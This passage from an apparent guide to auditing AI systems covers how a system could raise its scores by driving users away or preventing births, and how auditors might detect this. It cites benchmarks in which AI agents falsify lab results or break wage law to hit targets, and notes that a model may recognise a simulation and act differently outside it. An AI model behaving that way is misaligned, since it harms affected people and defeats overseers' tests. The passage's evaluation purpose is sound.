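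They also describe a test of the search engine Bing in which visits per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who didn't, but did not change significantly across all users. Some users had moved from the first group to the second. They were less active than average in the group they left and more active than average in the one they joined, so their move raised both averages. In the reply to Grill, the move from 21 raised two cohort averages in the same way. An auditor should therefore sort people by cost or satisfaction before the test begins, and never by anything the system can alter.

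Experiments can also end too soon. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a recommender that people keep joining and leaving. In one simulation, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for one group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for a larger group. Average quality rises at once from 0.625 to 0.637, and fewer people leave. Over time, though, the larger group shrinks. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period but ends up below it, and average quality settles at about 0.611.

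If the two versions share a budget, people who need a lot of staff time may leave one version and free up time that helps users of both. That gain won't show up as a difference between the versions.

### Offering the system an easy way to lose people

Before release, a developer can put the system in a simulated service where it could easily drive people away, and see whether it does. This tests the system the operator intends to use, whereas the unit tests for hidden incentives use very simple learners.

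*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts AI agents in 40 simulated workplaces, each with a numerical target, and checks whether they break rules to reach it. In one, an agent has to fill a quota of patients. It can invite the 30 who are eligible and miss the quota, or falsify the laboratory results of 25 others to meet it. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only rewards it. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own actions unethical. The benchmark doesn't measure whether agents remove users, but a developer could adapt it to do so by replacing the option to falsify results with a button that closes accounts.

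Whether agents break rules depends partly on how hard their target is. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) places agents in simulated economies where the target gets harder every ten periods. In one of them, the final cost target implies a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. In a trading scenario, agents broke no rules while a lawful trade could meet the target. Once none could, violations appeared suddenly for most models. Matched runs in which the target never became impossible had no violations.

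For the service with 100 users, suppose extra care could raise the 20 less satisfied people from 0.4 to at most 0.5. The system could then reach an average of at most 0.82 without losing anyone. A test with a target of 0.81 might find nothing, while the system could meet a target of 0.84 only by losing people. The developer should try both targets, and should repeat each run with a score that covers everyone on the original list, to tell whether the system is responding to the score or merely neglecting people. Some simulated users should be high-upkeep people with average scores.

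A system that leaves the button alone in a simulation may still lose people in other ways that nobody thought to simulate. A capable model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently outside it.

### Births that never happened

A child whose birth the system prevented has no earlier score to put into the formula, can't answer a survey and doesn't appear in any departure rate. Suppose 100 people have an average of 0.80, and without the system 20 children would have been born, ten who would reach 0.9 and ten who would reach 0.4. If the system prevents the births of the second ten, the average is 0.809 instead of 0.775. The auditor's records show the ten satisfied newcomers but have no entry for the ten children who were never born.

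The nearest equivalent to intention-to-treat is to assign couples at random to receive the system's advice or not, and count births among all the couples assigned. Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 10,000 couples in each group, chance would produce a gap as large as 1,200 births against 1,140 nearly one time in five. But if all 60 missing births were among 1,000 couples whose children the system would expect to be hard to satisfy, the gap in that subgroup would be 120 births against 60, which chance would almost never produce. The auditor therefore has to identify such couples in advance, using the same kind of information the system has.

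Even a clear gap has several possible explanations. Couples may have postponed having children, so the auditor would have to follow them for years. Or they may have learned something true and decided freely, as many people do when they get access to contraception. The auditor can't tell from a birth rate whether that happened or the system exaggerated the difficulties. To check for exaggeration, the auditor could send the system matched enquiries that differ only in how costly the future child is likely to be, and compare the advice. This would reveal a slant, but not how many births it had prevented.

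If a whole country already uses the system, there may be no untreated couples left to compare. The auditor then has to estimate how many children people would have had without the system, using earlier trends or other countries. Birth rates change for many reasons, and an error of a few percent in that estimate could be larger than the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor also has to guess how satisfied the missing children would have been, and no follow-up could correct that guess.
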